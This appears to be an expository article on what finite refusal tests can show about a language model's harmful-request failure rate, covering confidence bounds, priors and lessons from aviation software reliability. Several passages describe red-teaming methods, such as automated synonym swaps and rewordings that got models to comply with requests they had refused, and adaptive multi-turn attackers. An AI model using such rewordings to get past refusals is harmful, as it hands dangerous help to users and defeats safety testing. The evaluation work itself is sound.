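# What a finite set of test prompts can show about whether a language model refuses harmful requests

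## What does it mean to claim that a model refuses harmful requests?

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to help with most requests and refuse a small share of them, such as requests for help building a weapon or harassing a neighbour. Refusal testing measures how well that training worked. A tester sends the model a list of harmful prompts, judges whether each response gave the harmful help, and reports the result as a percentage. Developers publish these percentages in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

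A list of this kind holds hundreds or thousands of prompts, but users can phrase a harmful request in a practically unlimited number of ways, and the tester will have tried almost none of them. How much the percentage reveals about the untried prompts is a statistical question, but no one can answer it without first defining what "this model refuses harmful requests" means. That claim has at least three readings, and a model can satisfy one while badly failing another.

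### What goes into the percentage

Published lists of harmful requests are fairly short. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) combined three of them, taking 200 prompts from HarmBench, 520 from AdvBench and 313 from StrongREJECT, and added 30 handwritten prompts to fill gaps. About one prompt in six was a near-duplicate of another. Removing the duplicates and five out-of-scope prompts left 875.

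Developers also build their own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5.1 describes a test with prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic reports a "harmless response rate", the share of prompts for which the response did not facilitate the requested harm, so a response that redirects the user to something safe also passes. The rate was 94.67% when testers reached the model directly through its programming interface. It was 99.53% on the claude.ai website, where a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, precedes the user's input. The failure rate was therefore about eleven times higher through the programming interface (5.33% against 0.47%), although the underlying model was the same. Anyone who claims that a model refuses harmful requests therefore has to specify the configuration they mean. Neither figure includes the effect of the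 further safeguards that Anthropic adds in production.

A grader, either a person or another program, must also decide which responses are failures. Anthropic deliberately makes its own grader strict. In one case the model declined to name the injection dose the user wanted, then described how to make the injection safer. Anthropic's grader flagged many responses of this kind for their procedural detail, even when they discouraged drug use. A laxer grader would have passed a higher percentage of the same responses.

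The choice of prompts can also change the measured failure rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for conversations that the company chose because its existing models did not yet handle them well, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. The warning is fair, because a 5% failure rate on deliberately hard prompts would mean something very different from a 5% failure rate on everyday traffic.

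### One request, many wordings

A request is what the user wants, however they phrase it. A wording is one text that expresses the request, and a prompt is a wording sent to the model. Tests contain prompts, but most readers take away a claim about requests.

A program can quickly produce many wordings of a request. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) started from 97 prompts and wrote a program that swaps in synonyms, adds or deletes adjectives and adverbs, switches between "I" and "a person", paraphrases, or exchanges one social group for another (which arguably makes a new request). For example, it changed "Make an anonymous death menace" to "Create an anonymous death threat". Five runs of twenty minutes each yielded more than 11,000 rewordings under a permissive filter, and the researchers kept 1,836 to limit the cost of testing.

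Deciding which texts still express the original request takes judgement. The researchers checked 150 of the rewordings by hand and judged that 134 kept the harmful intent. The wording can also change whether a model refuses. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each refused more than 95% of the original prompts, but of 312 cases that automated graders flagged, human reviewers confirmed 19 in which a model refused the original and complied with a rewording.

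Nobody can close the gap by testing every wording. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has V tokens and the prompt is L tokens long, there are V choices for each position and so Vᴸ possible sequences. Take V = 100,000 and L = 20, which is roughly a fifteen-word sentence. Then

Vᴸ = (10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰,

a one followed by a hundred zeros.

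Most of those sequences are gibberish, but a tester who covered only the sensible ones that express a harmful request would still have a very large number to try. Suppose such a request has twenty places where the writer can choose among three equally good words. Those choices alone give 3²⁰ wordings, about 3.5 billion, and trying one per second would take some 110 years. A user can also translate the request, put it in a story or spread it over several messages.

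### Why each prompt has a failure probability

The same prompt, worded identically, can produce a refusal on one occasion and the harmful help on the next, because generating a response involves random draws. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the response is complete. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes this mechanism formally.

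The natural thing to attach to a prompt x is therefore a probability:

p(x) = the chance that one sampled response to x is a failure.

If p(x) = 0.02, then in the long run two responses in a hundred to that exact text give the harmful help. In practice "failure" means whatever the grader marks as one, so if the grader is itself erratic, a measured p(x) describes the model and the grader together. It also belongs to one set of settings. With a single prompt and a single model, Nazeri and colleagues saw no harmful responses at a temperature of 0.7 and four at a temperature of 1.0. (Temperature is the setting that controls how often the draws stray from the likeliest tokens.)

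Calculating p(x) exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all the harmful responses, but like the possible prompts, the possible responses are too many to list (again Vᴸ, where L is now the length of the response). The tester therefore has to estimate p(x) from samples, and one sample is weak evidence. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, give the example of two prompts, one that the model passes 60% of the time and one that it passes 99% of the time. The model is more likely than not to pass either one on a single try. A tester can remove the randomness by always taking the most likely token, but then the test no longer matches a product that samples its responses. On the harmful prompts that Kher and colleagues used, this method made the model look more reliable than repeated sampling did.

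### Three claims that sound alike

Once every prompt has its p(x), we can distinguish different readings of "this model refuses harmful requests." Some require a prompt distribution, D, which assigns each prompt a probability of occurring. D can describe how a tester picks prompts or how often people send each prompt in actual use. The distribution in actual use is called the operational profile.

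The average failure rate is the mean of p(x) over D:

mean = Σ D(x) · p(x), summed over all prompts x.

The failure rate on a distribution of prompts D is the chance that a prompt drawn from D, answered once, leads to a failure. A tester can estimate it by drawing prompts from D, taking one response to each and counting the failures. Headline percentages like Anthropic's are averages of this kind over the test's own mix of prompts.

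A developer may want to know instead how common the risky prompts are. For that one picks a threshold t, say 0.1, and takes the share of prompts under D that lie above it:

share = Pr[p(x) > t], with x drawn from D.

How far above the threshold a prompt lies makes no difference to the share.

A worst-case claim covers every prompt in a stated set S. The quantity behind it is the largest failure probability in the set:

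maximum = max p(x), over all x in S.

On this reading, every prompt counts equally, however rarely anyone would type it. That is the right standard if some users will deliberately search for harmful requests that the model fails to refuse.

These three numbers can differ widely even for ten wordings of one request, and a developer could truthfully publish any of them. Suppose the ten wordings are equally likely, nine have p = 0, and the tenth has p = 0.5. (The zeros are a simplification. Nazeri and colleagues note that the true probability is rarely exactly zero.) The mean is 0.5/10, or 5%. One of the ten wordings is above the threshold of 0.1, so the share is 10%. The maximum is 50%.

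Small changes to the example show what each number responds to:

| Ten wordings | Mean | Share above 0.1 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at p = 0, one at p = 0.5, equally likely | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| All ten at p = 0.05, equally likely | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Nine at p = 0, one at p = 0.5, and users send only that one | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Nine at p = 0, one at p = 0.5, which makes up one prompt in a million | 0.00005% | 0.0001% | 50% |

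The top two rows have the same average failure rate, but only one of them contains a wording that makes the model fail half the time. The bottom two rows use the same model as the top row and change only the users. The average failure rate differs by a factor of a million between those two rows, but the maximum does not change.

A tester who samples one response to each of the ten wordings in the top row will see 100% refusals half the time and 90% the other half, but never the true average of 95%. A tester who sees 100% has no evidence that the model sometimes complies with the tenth wording. Even if a model refuses in all n independent tests, the result supports only an upper limit on its average failure rate, about 3/n at 95% confidence.

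Real data can resemble the toy example. Kher and colleagues sampled GPT-4o-mini repeatedly on 100 harmful prompts from the JailbreakBench list and computed the same three summaries, expressed as refusals. The model refused a majority of the prompts more than 95% of the time. However, the researchers estimated a 0.9 probability that there was at least one prompt the model refused in fewer than 2% of attempts. One such prompt among a hundred adds about one percentage point to the average failure rate and pushes the maximum above 98%. The study recorded refusals and did not measure harm, so a prompt the model nearly always answers may be one whose answer does little damage. Whether such a prompt belongs in S has to be settled before the maximum can be interpreted.

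OpenAI reports a worst-case success rate for GPT-6 Astra against attackers that adjust their strategy over several turns. With a budget of n attempts, the model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all n. This is a much stricter measure than an average, but "worst-case" here means the worst of n tries by particular attackers. Other prompts they might have sent could have produced a worse result.

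### What certifying a claim would take

A certificate is a bound on failure that comes with a stated mathematical guarantee. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for writing the claims that such guarantees cover. One example is the claim that a model's response is safe with probability at least 0.99 on a given distribution of harm-eliciting prompts. A claim like this is definite enough to certify only if it specifies a property that a grader can check, a distribution of prompts and a minimum probability.

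To test a claim of this form, the tester draws N prompts independently from the distribution, counts the k safe responses, and uses N and k to compute a confidence interval for the true probability. A 95% interval computed this way contains the true value in at least 95% of repeated tests. This guarantee covers only the average under the named distribution, so it does not apply if users send a different mix of prompts. Testing a claim about the share of risky prompts takes more work, because the tester must usually sample many responses to each drawn prompt to judge whether its p(x) is above or below the threshold.

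A worst-case claim that could be certified would state that p(x) is at most ε for every prompt x in S, and would specify both the set S and the tolerance ε. If S is a short list, the tester can sample every prompt repeatedly. If S contains every wording of a request, sampling leaves nearly all of it untested, so a guarantee would have to come from mathematical reasoning about the model or from a proven link between the tested and untested prompts. A single prompt whose failure probability is shown to exceed ε refutes the claim, but no number of refusals on a sample of S proves it. Moshood and colleagues follow this rule in their reporting. For three of the nine claims from developers' system cards that their prompts could contradict, no rewording did so, and they recorded those three as "no counterexample observed" rather than as verified.

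## What can be concluded when every tested prompt is refused?

If a tester draws 300 harmful prompts independently from a prompt distribution D, sends each one to the model once, and the model refuses them all, the measured failure rate is 0%. A model that occasionally fails could easily have produced the same result. The tester can calculate how high the average failure rate on D would have to be to make 300 refusals in a row unlikely.

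Surgeons faced the same problem in the 1990s, when some were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths, or even no complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them of a formula that Hanley and Lippman-Hand had published in 1983. If none of n patients suffered an event, its probability is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Eypasch and colleagues applied the formula to published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major vascular injury, and found that the true rate could have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series.

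### Deriving the rule of three

Write p for the average failure rate on D. A randomly drawn prompt, answered once, passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent prompts all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which a clean result has only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which leaves

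p ≈ 2.996/n ≈ 3/n.

For 300 prompts, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate. The exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/300), is 0.99%. If the true failure rate were higher, more than 95% of such tests would include at least one failure.

The 5% is a convention. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the general bound as 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the error the tester will accept. For 99% confidence, α is 0.01, and since ln 0.01 is about −4.6, the bound is about 4.6/n.

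Statistical software often reports a 95% upper limit of 3.7/n instead for the same data, usually because it computes a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval. This interval splits the 5% error equally between its lower and upper limits, so the upper limit solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025, and ln 0.025 is about −3.7. Bland's *Detecting a single event* uses this version. When every prompt is refused, the lower limit is zero, and no rate can be below zero, so half of the permitted error goes unused. A tester who only wants to claim that the failure rate is below some figure can use the one-sided bound.

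| Clean prompts (n) | 95% bound, exact | 3/n | 99% bound | Upper limit of two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 4.50% | 3.62% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 1.52% | 1.22% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% | 0.459% | 0.368% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002996% | 0.0003% | 0.00046% | 0.00037% |

The same rule gives the number of prompts, n, needed to support a bound of p, which is about 3/p. A bound of 1% requires 299 prompts, all refused, and a bound of one in a thousand requires about 3,000. One in a million requires about 3 million, and one in a billion requires about 3 billion, which would take 95 years at one prompt per second.

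Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters*, says that anyone who wants a bound of one in a thousand should run 3,000 trials and "hope for the best". The tester gets that bound only if the model refuses every prompt, and even a good model may not. If the true failure rate is one in 2,000, half the rate the tester is trying to rule out, the model has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 prompts.

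Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to published test suites. A clean run on the 520 prompts of AdvBench gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, and a clean run on the largest suite in the review, with 2,100 items, gives 0.14%. Kaur also compares how likely a clean run is at different failure rates. With 520 prompts, a clean run is about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is substantial evidence for the lower rate. It is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so the same test can be nearly worthless as evidence about rare failures. A model that fails on average once in a thousand prompts would pass all 520 of them 59% of the time.

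These conclusions assume that the model refused every tested prompt. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a 0% failure rate reported without a denominator or rounding rule does not establish zero failures. One failure in 300 is 0.33%, which rounds to 0% in a table of whole percentages.

### When a prompt does fail

The Clopper-Pearson method extends the same reasoning to any number of failures. If the tester saw k failures in n prompts, the upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have only a 5% chance. For one failure in 300, that means adding the probability of no failures to the probability of exactly one:

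(1 − p)³⁰⁰ + 300 · p · (1 − p)²⁹⁹ = 0.05

The equation includes a factor of 300 because any of the 300 prompts could have been the one that failed. It has no simple solution, but Scholz shows that the standard spreadsheet function BETAINV(0.95, k + 1, n − k) will solve it. The upper bound is about 1.6%, almost five times the observed rate of 0.33%. A second failure would raise the bound to about 2.1%.

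A tester can plan to allow one failure, but getting a bound of 1% then takes 473 prompts instead of 299. The tester has to choose between the two plans before starting. Someone who runs 299 prompts, sees one failure and only then extends the test to 473 gives the model two chances to pass. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would pass this way 7.6% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

Kaur works through a case from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early chatbot. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 held-out prompts, and its evaluation flagged four prompts for leading to a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The two-sided interval for the share of prompts flagged is 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive single responses, but the share of responses that were harmful can't be calculated from the card, because it does not give the number of harmful responses among the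 1,640 sampled.

Many evaluations use a simpler interval based on the normal distribution, or bell curve. Writing p̂ for the observed failure rate, it is

p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

With zero failures, the square root is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The formula uses the variation within the data to estimate how much results would vary from test to test, and data with no failures has no variation. The formula is hardly better with one failure in 300. Its interval then runs from −0.32% to 0.99%, while the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval goes up to 1.84%.

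In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulations with a known true rate to test intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT), the result behind the bell-curve formula. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, an approximation that behaves better near 0% and 100%, or a Bayesian interval. They don't recommend Clopper-Pearson because its intervals are usually wider than necessary. Scholz takes the opposite view for rare accidents and defects, treating the extra width as a precaution.

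For refusal tests, Scholz seems to have the better argument. When a model refuses all 300 test prompts, the one-sided Wilson limit on its failure rate is 0.89%, slightly below the exact bound. But a model with a true failure rate just above 0.89% would refuse all 300 almost 7% of the time, so the actual error would exceed the stated 5% in the case that matters here.

### What 95% confidence means

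The 95% in this result is the method's success rate over repeated tests, not a probability about any one model. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, therefore rejects the reading "there is a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 1%."

The difference can be large. Imagine 10,000 models, of which 9,900 have a failure rate of 2% and 100 have a failure rate of 0.1%. Each takes the 300-prompt test. About 23 of the worse models refuse every prompt by luck, as do about 74 of the better ones. All of these models get the same upper bound of 0.99% on their failure rate, yet about 24% of them have a true rate of 2%. The method still meets its 95% confidence level, since it gives a false bound to only 23 of the 9,900 worse models. If the two kinds of model had been equally common, only about 0.3% of those that refused every prompt would have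 had the 2% rate.

To state the probability that this particular model's failure rate is below 1%, the tester needs a prior distribution, which says how plausible each failure rate was before the test. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the data. If the prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, the bound after 300 refusals in 300 prompts is almost the same as the one from the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for someone with little information, puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100% and gives a bound of about 0.64%. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) found that only two of the common priors of this kind agree with the rule. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues from such conflicts that analysts should put what they know into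 the prior.

A tester can avoid relying on a prior by making a weaker claim, such as "a model with a failure rate of 1% or more would have passed this test less than 5% of the time." This claim doesn't depend on what anyone believed beforehand, but it still assumes that the prompts are independent and that the grader catches the failures.

### From a rate to a number of failures

A rate becomes easier to judge once it is multiplied by the number of times people use the model. If the failure rate is p and users send m prompts from the same distribution, the expected number of failures is p · m, and the chance of at least one is

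1 − (1 − p)ᵐ ≈ 1 − e^(−p·m).

At a failure rate of one in a million, a million queries give one expected failure and a 63% chance of at least one. Ten million queries give ten expected failures and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of none. Here m counts only queries of the kind that D describes, so if D covers harmful requests, ordinary questions do not count.

The 300-prompt test only bounds the failure rate at 1%, which allows for 10,000 failures in a million harmful queries. A million tests without a failure would lower the bound to three expected failures per million queries, but at that rate there is still a 95% chance of at least one. To show with 95% confidence that a million queries have less than a 5% chance of producing any failure, a developer would have to show that the rate is below about 5 in 100 million. That takes about 58 million tests without a failure, or 58 for every query the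 developer wants to cover.

The next sample can contain more than three failures, although people have used the rule to set three as the maximum. Tuyl and colleagues call this extension incorrect. If the true failure rate were 1%, the next 300 prompts would produce three failures on average, and more than three about 35% of the time.

### Choosing the next prompt during the test

The bounds above assume that the tester fixes the number of prompts in advance. The tester would often need fewer samples if they checked the results during testing and used the remaining samples where they would be most informative. Kher and colleagues developed a Bayesian method for doing this on a fixed list of prompts.

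The method keeps a separate probability distribution for each prompt's refusal rate and updates it after every response. The tester wants to know how many prompts have a refusal rate above a chosen threshold, such as 0.95. For each prompt, let g be the current probability that its refusal rate is at or below the threshold. The method measures uncertainty about the count by summing g(1 − g) over all prompts. A prompt adds nothing to this sum if g is 0 or 1, and it adds the most when g is 0.5. At each step, the program samples one more response to the prompt for which doing so is expected to reduce the sum the most. The Bayesian calculation remains valid when prompts are chosen this way, but ordinary confidence intervals would need correcting.

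Kher and colleagues ran the method to a fixed budget and measured how quickly its estimate approached the one based on all their stored responses. They do not set a formal rule for when to stop. A tester could choose a target for the remaining uncertainty and stop once it fell below that target.

In the JailbreakBench test of GPT-4o-mini, the method saved no responses at a threshold of 0.95 compared with sampling every prompt in turn. At thresholds of 0.8 and below, it reached the same accuracy with 54% to 84% fewer responses. The rule of three helps explain this difference. Establishing with 95% confidence that the model refuses a particular prompt more than 95% of the time takes 59 refusals in a row, while a threshold of 80% takes only 14. In the stored data, the model refused 95 of the 100 prompts more than 95% of the time. Nearly every prompt therefore needed a long run of refusals, so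 choosing among them could save little. At the lower thresholds, the method settled the easy prompts quickly and had more of the budget left for the doubtful ones.

The prior also mattered a great deal on this list. With a budget averaging five responses per prompt, switching among five reasonable priors changed the average error in the estimated count by 60 prompts or more out of 100, whether or not the program chose the prompts adaptively. Five refusals in five responses are too few to show that a prompt's refusal rate is above 95%. Under a prior that treats all rates as equally plausible, the probability that the rate is above 95% is still only 26% after those five refusals.

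### A list of prompts or a population of prompts

Kher and colleagues' results apply only to the 100 prompts on the list, which they name as a limitation. In the 300-prompt example, the bound applies to D as a whole because the tester drew the prompts at random from D. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the larger population of similar questions. The two can differ, and generalized accuracy has wider intervals because a different draw of questions might have given a different result.

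The two can differ greatly when the tester samples each prompt repeatedly. Suppose the tester collects 100 responses to each of the same 300 prompts, and all 30,000 are refusals. This is strong evidence about the list. At 95% confidence, the bound on its average failure rate falls to 0.01%, and even the worst prompt on it fails at most 3% of the time.

Repeating the same 300 prompts leaves the bound for D at about 1%. If the model always complied with 1% of the prompts in D and always refused the rest, a random draw of 300 would miss every prompt it complies with 4.9% of the time, and repeating those 300 would never reveal the compliance. To lower the bound, the tester has to draw new prompts from D.

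## Why can testing alone not show an extremely low failure rate?

The upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, so a tester can keep lowering it by drawing new prompts from D until the money runs out. Research on aviation software shows the limits of this approach. The target usually quoted for critical equipment on civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite an estimate that even this rate leaves a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They and, in separate work, two NASA researchers concluded that nobody could show software to be this reliable before it goes into service. Part of their argument also applies to language models.

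### A million years of testing

Software does not wear out. Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that a program's answer to a given input is either right or wrong, and that failures look random only because the inputs arrive unpredictably. If every input has the same chance of causing a failure, the formula already given for the probability of at least one harmful response in a series of queries also gives the probability of at least one program failure in a series of inputs.

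Butler and Finelli take a target of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which allows the system to fail on one flight in a billion. The mean time to failure is then

10 hours / 10⁻⁹ = 10¹⁰ hours.

The direct way to check this is to run several copies of the system under realistic conditions and wait for one to fail. With n copies, the expected wait is 10¹⁰/n hours:

| Copies on test | Expected wait for the first failure |
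|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even these figures are optimistic, because one failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate and, as Butler and Finelli note, budgets rarely allow more than ten copies of such expensive systems. A test designed to end without any failure would take even longer. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at most one failure in 10¹⁰ hours requires 3 × 10¹⁰ hours without a failure, or 3.4 million years for a single copy.

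### Fixing bugs and extrapolating

When a program fails a test, its developers normally fix the bug and resume testing, and the failure rate usually drops. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this improvement and extends it. The developers can then estimate the current failure rate without running the final version for millions of years.

Butler and Finelli tried this with data on a program called A1. A1 failed on 98% of inputs with one bug removed and on 0.077% with six removed. On the fitted curve, each further fix divides the failure probability by about four. A flight computer that reads ten inputs a second handles 360,000 of them in ten hours, so the target of 10⁻⁹ per flight becomes 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The curve reaches that level after 23 fixes. But the developers have to see the 23rd bug before they can fix it, and it would appear about once in 10¹⁴ inputs. At ten inputs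 a second, they would wait 340,000 years. For five other programs from the same experiment, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the estimated mean time to the next one was 289 seconds. After 130 failures it was 1,054 seconds, 3.6 times as long, but the total running time had grown almost twelvefold. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so the remaining bugs are harder to find and fixing each one helps less. In a study of large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of running.

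The number of bugs fixed is therefore a poor guide to reliability. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, calculates that removing 100 of these 5,000-year faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that appears every five years prevents 0.2. Similarly, if a developer reports having patched hundreds of jailbreaks, prompts crafted to get around a model's refusals, we can't infer much about the failure rate unless we know how often users would have sent those prompts.

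Engineers have also tried redundancy, which works well for hardware. Separate teams write three versions of a program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together in about three runs out of 10¹². But Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli add that testing cannot establish independence at the rates that matter. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would most likely produce no joint failures. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would estimate the system's failure rate at 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, more than 300 times too low.

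An AI developer who places a separate filter in front of a model has the same difficulty. Suppose the filter misses one harmful prompt in a thousand and the model complies with one in a thousand. The combined failure rate is one in a million only if the two fail independently. A strange wording that confuses the filter may confuse the model too, so the true rate could be as high as one in a thousand. To get a bound of one in a million by testing the combination, the developer would still need to run 3 million harmful prompts without a failure.

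### What a clean run predicts

Most people want to know how likely a system is to fail in the period ahead. An upper bound on the failure rate does not directly give that probability. Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics to calculate it.

Suppose a program has run for a time t₀ without failing. If its unknown failure rate is λ, the probability of such a run was e^(−λt₀). To represent an observer who starts out ignorant, Littlewood and Strigini treat every value of λ as equally plausible beforehand. The clean run turns this prior into a distribution with density t₀e^(−λt₀), which favours low rates. Averaging the chance of surviving a further time t over that distribution gives

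P(no failure for a further time t) = ∫ e^(−λt) · t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t).

With no other evidence, a program that has run for some time without failure has an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failure. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 1/2 chance of running for another 1,000, but only a 1 in 1,001 chance of running for another million. An observer would need to see a billion hours without failure before the chance of a billion more reached 1/2.

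Prompts can be treated in the same way, using the average failure rate p in place of λ. If every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start, then after n clean tests p has density (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the next N prompts are also clean is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᴺ · (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + N + 1).

Littlewood and Wright (1997) did this calculation in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* for a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. If the system handles 4,602 simulated emergencies without failure, the assessor can be 99% confident that its failure probability is below one in a thousand. Yet the chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 emergencies is 17.8%. Littlewood and Wright warn against treating the failure probability as one in a thousand just because 99% confidence is high.

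If a model has refused all 300 test prompts, the chance that it also refuses the next million harmful queries is 301/1,000,301, or 0.03%, assuming a uniform prior on its failure rate. The table compares this result with the one from the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on failure rates near zero.

| Clean test prompts | Chance that the next million are clean, uniform prior | Same, Jeffreys prior |
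|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.03% | 1.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.3% | 5.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 71% |
| 19,000,000 | 95% | 97.5% |

After 300 prompts, the two forecasts differ by a factor of almost 60, although both priors are meant to represent ignorance. A million clean queries are likely only if the failure rate is around one in a million or lower. A test of 300 prompts can hardly distinguish such a rate from one in 10,000, so the forecast depends mostly on the prior. After 19 million prompts, the choice between these two priors barely matters.

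With the uniform prior, a 95% chance of no failures in a million future queries requires 19 million test prompts without a failure, or 19 for each future query. The earlier figure of 58 per query was higher because it also required 95% confidence that the failure rate was low enough.

### Strong conclusions need strong prior beliefs

An observer who starts out fairly confident in a system will make a more favorable forecast from the same test. Littlewood and Strigini examined how confident the observer would have to be to conclude, from a 1,000-hour test, that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. They found that some prior beliefs would support this conclusion, but a typical example already gave the program a 46% chance before the test began. The 1,000 hours without failure raised this to 50%, so nearly all of the observer's confidence came from the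 prior belief.

Few people could specify a complete prior for a language model's failure rate. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, let assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, then find the worst forecast consistent with those beliefs. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that the failure rate is at most one in ten million, and has no opinion about how the other 10% is spread over higher rates. Before any testing, the chance that the model refuses a million harmful queries in a row is at least 81.44%. After 300 tests without a failure, this lower bound would be 81.46%. Ten million tests without a failure would raise it to about 90%.

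Almost all of the confidence in this example comes from the developer's initial belief. To establish that belief by testing alone, the developer would need about 23 million prompts without a failure. Otherwise, the belief has to rest on other evidence, such as an understanding of how the system works.

In many branches of engineering, continuity helps engineers predict untested cases from tested ones. If a beam holds ten tonnes, we can expect it to hold any smaller load. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually lacks this property, because its failures come from particular combinations of events and no single quantity like weight measures how severe a test is. For example, a program can work on inputs 41 and 43 but crash on 42.

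Language models may be somewhat more predictable than ordinary programs, which need not treat similar inputs alike. The models learn from examples and often respond similarly to similar wordings. But a tester looking for rare failures cares about the exceptions, and Moshood and colleagues found some by making small changes such as swapping synonyms. Prompts also cannot be ranked by difficulty so that refusing one guarantees that the model will refuse all the easier ones.

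Models are also harder to test than ordinary programs. Littlewood notes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (2000) that a program that fails on an input will fail on it again whenever the same circumstances recur, until someone fixes the fault. By the same logic, a program that passes on an input once will pass again in the same circumstances. A language model samples its responses, so it may refuse a prompt once and comply with that same prompt the next time.

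### Prompts are cheaper to test than flight computers

The figure of a million years assumes that the flight computer handles ten inputs a second and that engineers test it at the same speed. Butler and Finelli also consider slower systems. If each test takes R seconds, the system receives K inputs an hour, and the target is a failure probability P over t hours, the expected test time is

R · K · t / P.

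If R stays at 0.1 seconds, a system that receives one input an hour needs 32 years of testing instead of 1.14 million years, and one that receives an input a month needs 16 days. Butler and Finelli therefore accept that testing can establish extreme reliability for a very slow system that engineers can test very quickly. They exclude such systems because the real-time control software they were writing about seldom works that way.

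A very low failure rate is much easier to test for in refusals than in a flight computer, because the claim concerns individual prompts rather than ten hours of continuous operation, and a developer can run many copies of a model at once. Bounding the failure rate at one in a billion would take 3 billion prompts without a failure, or about 35 days of testing at a thousand prompts per second. If each prompt cost a tenth of a cent, including grading, the total would be $3 million, which a large AI company can afford.

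The amount of testing still has to grow with the amount of use. If users send 10 million harmful queries a year, a 95% chance of a year without failures requires 190 million clean tests under the uniform prior, and twice as many if the number of queries doubles. Prompts are also easy to send, which helps attackers as well as testers. Zhao adds that attackers can adapt their inputs to a system's defences, so their prompts need not follow the distribution the tester sampled.

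Most published refusal rates are far from the limit that worried the aviation researchers. A test of several hundred to a thousand prompts will usually detect failures as common as those Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.1. The limit matters when even one failure could be catastrophic, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and a developer wants to claim a failure rate like one in 100 million.

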